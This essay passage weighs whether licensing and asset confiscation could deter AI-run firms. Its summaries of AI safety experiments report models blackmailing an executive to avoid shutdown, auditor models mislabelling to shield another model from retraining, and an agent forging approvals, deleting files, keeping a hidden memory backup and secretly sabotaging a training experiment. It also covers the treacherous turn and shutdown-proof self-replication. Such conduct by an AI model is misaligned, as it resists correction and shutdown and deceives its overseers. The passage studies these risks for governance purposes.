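An AI might behave well for years because it is weak, then turn on people once it is strong enough to succeed. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues consider it as an objection to A-corps, the human-owned companies that AIs would run through secure digital certificates. By letting AIs control money and compute, A-corps might make this turn happen sooner.

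They reply that such an AI would probably seek resources anyway, and would use less visible methods if it had no legal ones. The legal system can monitor the resources an A-corp gathers, so it can confiscate them and dissolve the A-corp. Having a dependable way to build wealth also makes rebellion less attractive. Other A-corps that profit from trade and order would have their own reasons to stop a rogue. Finally, A-corps would need tools to detect disloyal AIs among their subordinates, and people could use the same tools to monitor A-corps.

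Visibility helps, but less with an AI that is waiting for a chance to defect, because there may be no offense to punish until it does. Arbel and colleagues mention that voters could tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness, but a patient AI would take care to build an excellent record.

Wealth gives an AI something to lose, but it also gives it the means to rebel. Suppose seizing power would be worth $10 billion to an AI. By the formula above, if its A-corp is worth $100 million, it will make the attempt when its chance of success is above 1%. If its A-corp is worth $1 billion, the threshold rises to 9%. But if the extra money also raises its chance of success from 0.5% to 20%, the AI will try to seize power at $1 billion when it would not have at $100 million.

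The hope that other A-corps would intervene depends on their having different goals. Thousands of A-corps might run on three or four models, and Salib and Goldstein point out that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate act as a single decision-maker. If one copy turned, the rest might join it. Arbel and colleagues suggest elsewhere that governments could require developers to vary how they train AIs, and their reply to the treacherous turn probably needs such a rule.

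Relying on AIs to police each other may also fail, because an AI inspector may protect another AI whose objections it shares. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), AI auditors had to report whether another model had obeyed its operator. The instructions warned that a report of disobedience would lead to retraining that removed the audited model's refusal to do the task. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 made no such errors. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a report of obedience would count against the audited model's behavior, none of the three gave a wrong label in 30 runs.

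Arbel and colleagues give a decent reason to prefer registered AI-run firms to unregistered ones, but they don't show that the threat of confiscation would prevent a treacherous turn. An AI planning one would wait until it expected to escape the penalty. It is safer to limit how much any one model can control, however well it has behaved.

### Acting before the license is gone

The threat of revocation can also cause misconduct, because a firm that has already broken a rule has a reason to hide the evidence. If destroying records would cut its chance of losing a $90 million license from 50% to 10%, doing so is worth $36 million to the firm. An honest firm that expects an unfair decision might also destroy records, or move its assets abroad before the decision.

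In 2025 Anthropic studied how AI models behave when they face replacement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known scenario. An AI monitoring email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge, discovers that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic tested whether the AI would use the affair to stop him.

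Anthropic ran the experiment on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives an example of a model's reasoning in this kind of test. The model noted that its plan could count as blackmail, but went ahead because shutdown would end its ability to serve American interests, its assigned goal.

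In the experiment, the AI was almost certain to lose everything if it behaved well, and blackmail might save it. Misconduct therefore lowered its chance of loss, and having more to lose would only have strengthened the temptation. This is the reverse of the resource argument for deterring AIs, in which having more to lose discourages misconduct.

The experiment had important limits. Its designers deliberately left the models few good alternatives and placed the compromising emails where the models would find them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real use.

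According to Anthropic's summary, quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the earlier blackmail mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations. When those models had to use tools, they seem to have relied on what they had learned about AIs from fiction and other text.

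Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct with training that had little to do with penalties. They measured its average rate of misconduct on three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar situations cut the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behavior, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, produced the same improvement. After that training, the model reasoned that it should accept a legitimate decision to shut it down.

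A perfect score on the test doesn't prove that a model would behave well outside it. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the test. Lynch and colleagues also report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

Lynch and colleagues' simulations, run on models current in mid-2026, include a close parallel to a firm that fears losing its license. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a cybersecurity agent and read messages about a review that might restrict its autonomy. It introduced security procedures without permission and forged a manager's approval. After learning that it could lose its access for making unauthorized changes, it deleted files. In another simulation, it was instructed to accept shutdown gracefully, but it backed up its memory and kept a hidden copy after its operator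 told it to remove the backup.

A third simulation suggests that restricting open protest may be risky. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment, and the project leader restricted its right to post in the discussion. In one run, Gemini reasoned that people would restart the experiment if it canceled the experiment openly, so it secretly made the experiment ineffective. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Eleven other models interfered secretly only once in 220 runs combined, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. Nobody ran the simulation without the restriction, so the restriction's effect is uncertain.

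Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so we can't use these rates to judge which models are safest. Anthropic reviewed real incidents in which Claude had been told to carry out cyberattacks and found that Claude never tried to hide what it had done, so an AI that misbehaves evidently doesn't always conceal it.

Leniency towards firms that report their own violations would reduce the danger. In an AI-run firm, the agent that handles email may read the regulator's warning letter before any human does, so the regulator should also contact the owners separately. Before sending the warning, it should order the companies that host the agent to preserve the agent's records.

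### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argue that threats alone cannot keep the peace between humans and capable AIs with different goals. In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack by humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, humans nothing |
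| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI gets nothing, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get payoffs of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. A legal penalty doesn't change this, because the AI already expects humans to shut it down if they can.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a penalty can influence an AI only if the AI has a stake in the system. They would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. If each small trade between humans and AIs is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. The AI now has something to lose, and the law can fine it or bar it from some kinds of business, much as a crooked lawyer can be disbarred.

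The argument fits the blackmail experiment, in which the AI had no future to protect by behaving well. But the model does not account for distant gains being worth less. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the AI is patient enough. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series never totals more than 5,000.

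With one trade a day and a dollar next year worth 90 cents today, an endless series of trades is worth about 10,400, which makes peace better than attacking. If there is also a 30% chance each year that trade will end anyway, the value drops to about 2,400, and attacking becomes the better choice. A short expected future therefore weakens the case for peace through trade, just as it weakens the threat of losing a license.

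The threat of revocation can also fail if the AI doesn't trust humans to keep the peace, because attacking is still the best response to an expected attack, even when trade would be worth more. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it does better to keep the peace only if it sees at least a 50% chance that humans will too. If trade is worth 20,000, a chance of about 6% is enough. A more valuable permission therefore reduces how much trust the AI needs, but a regulator that revokes permissions unpredictably also reduces how much trust it has.

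Salib and Goldstein accept that their solution would fail for an AI that could defeat humanity at almost no cost or had nothing to gain from trading with people. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, since it might still save scarce computing power by paying humans to do other work. They also recognize that an AI could spend its earnings on becoming that powerful, which is why they would give it duties as well as rights. For licensing, their argument supports permissions that an AI-run firm can count on keeping if it behaves well, and strict limits on how powerful it can become.

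### When cutting off compute is not enough

All of this assumes that the authorities can carry out the threat. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggest that some AIs may soon be able to keep running with no central point where anyone could shut them off. Cutting off a firm's compute might then close the firm without stopping its AI. Such an AI could still lose the firm's permits, bank accounts and customers, but that would deter it only if it needed them to achieve its goal.
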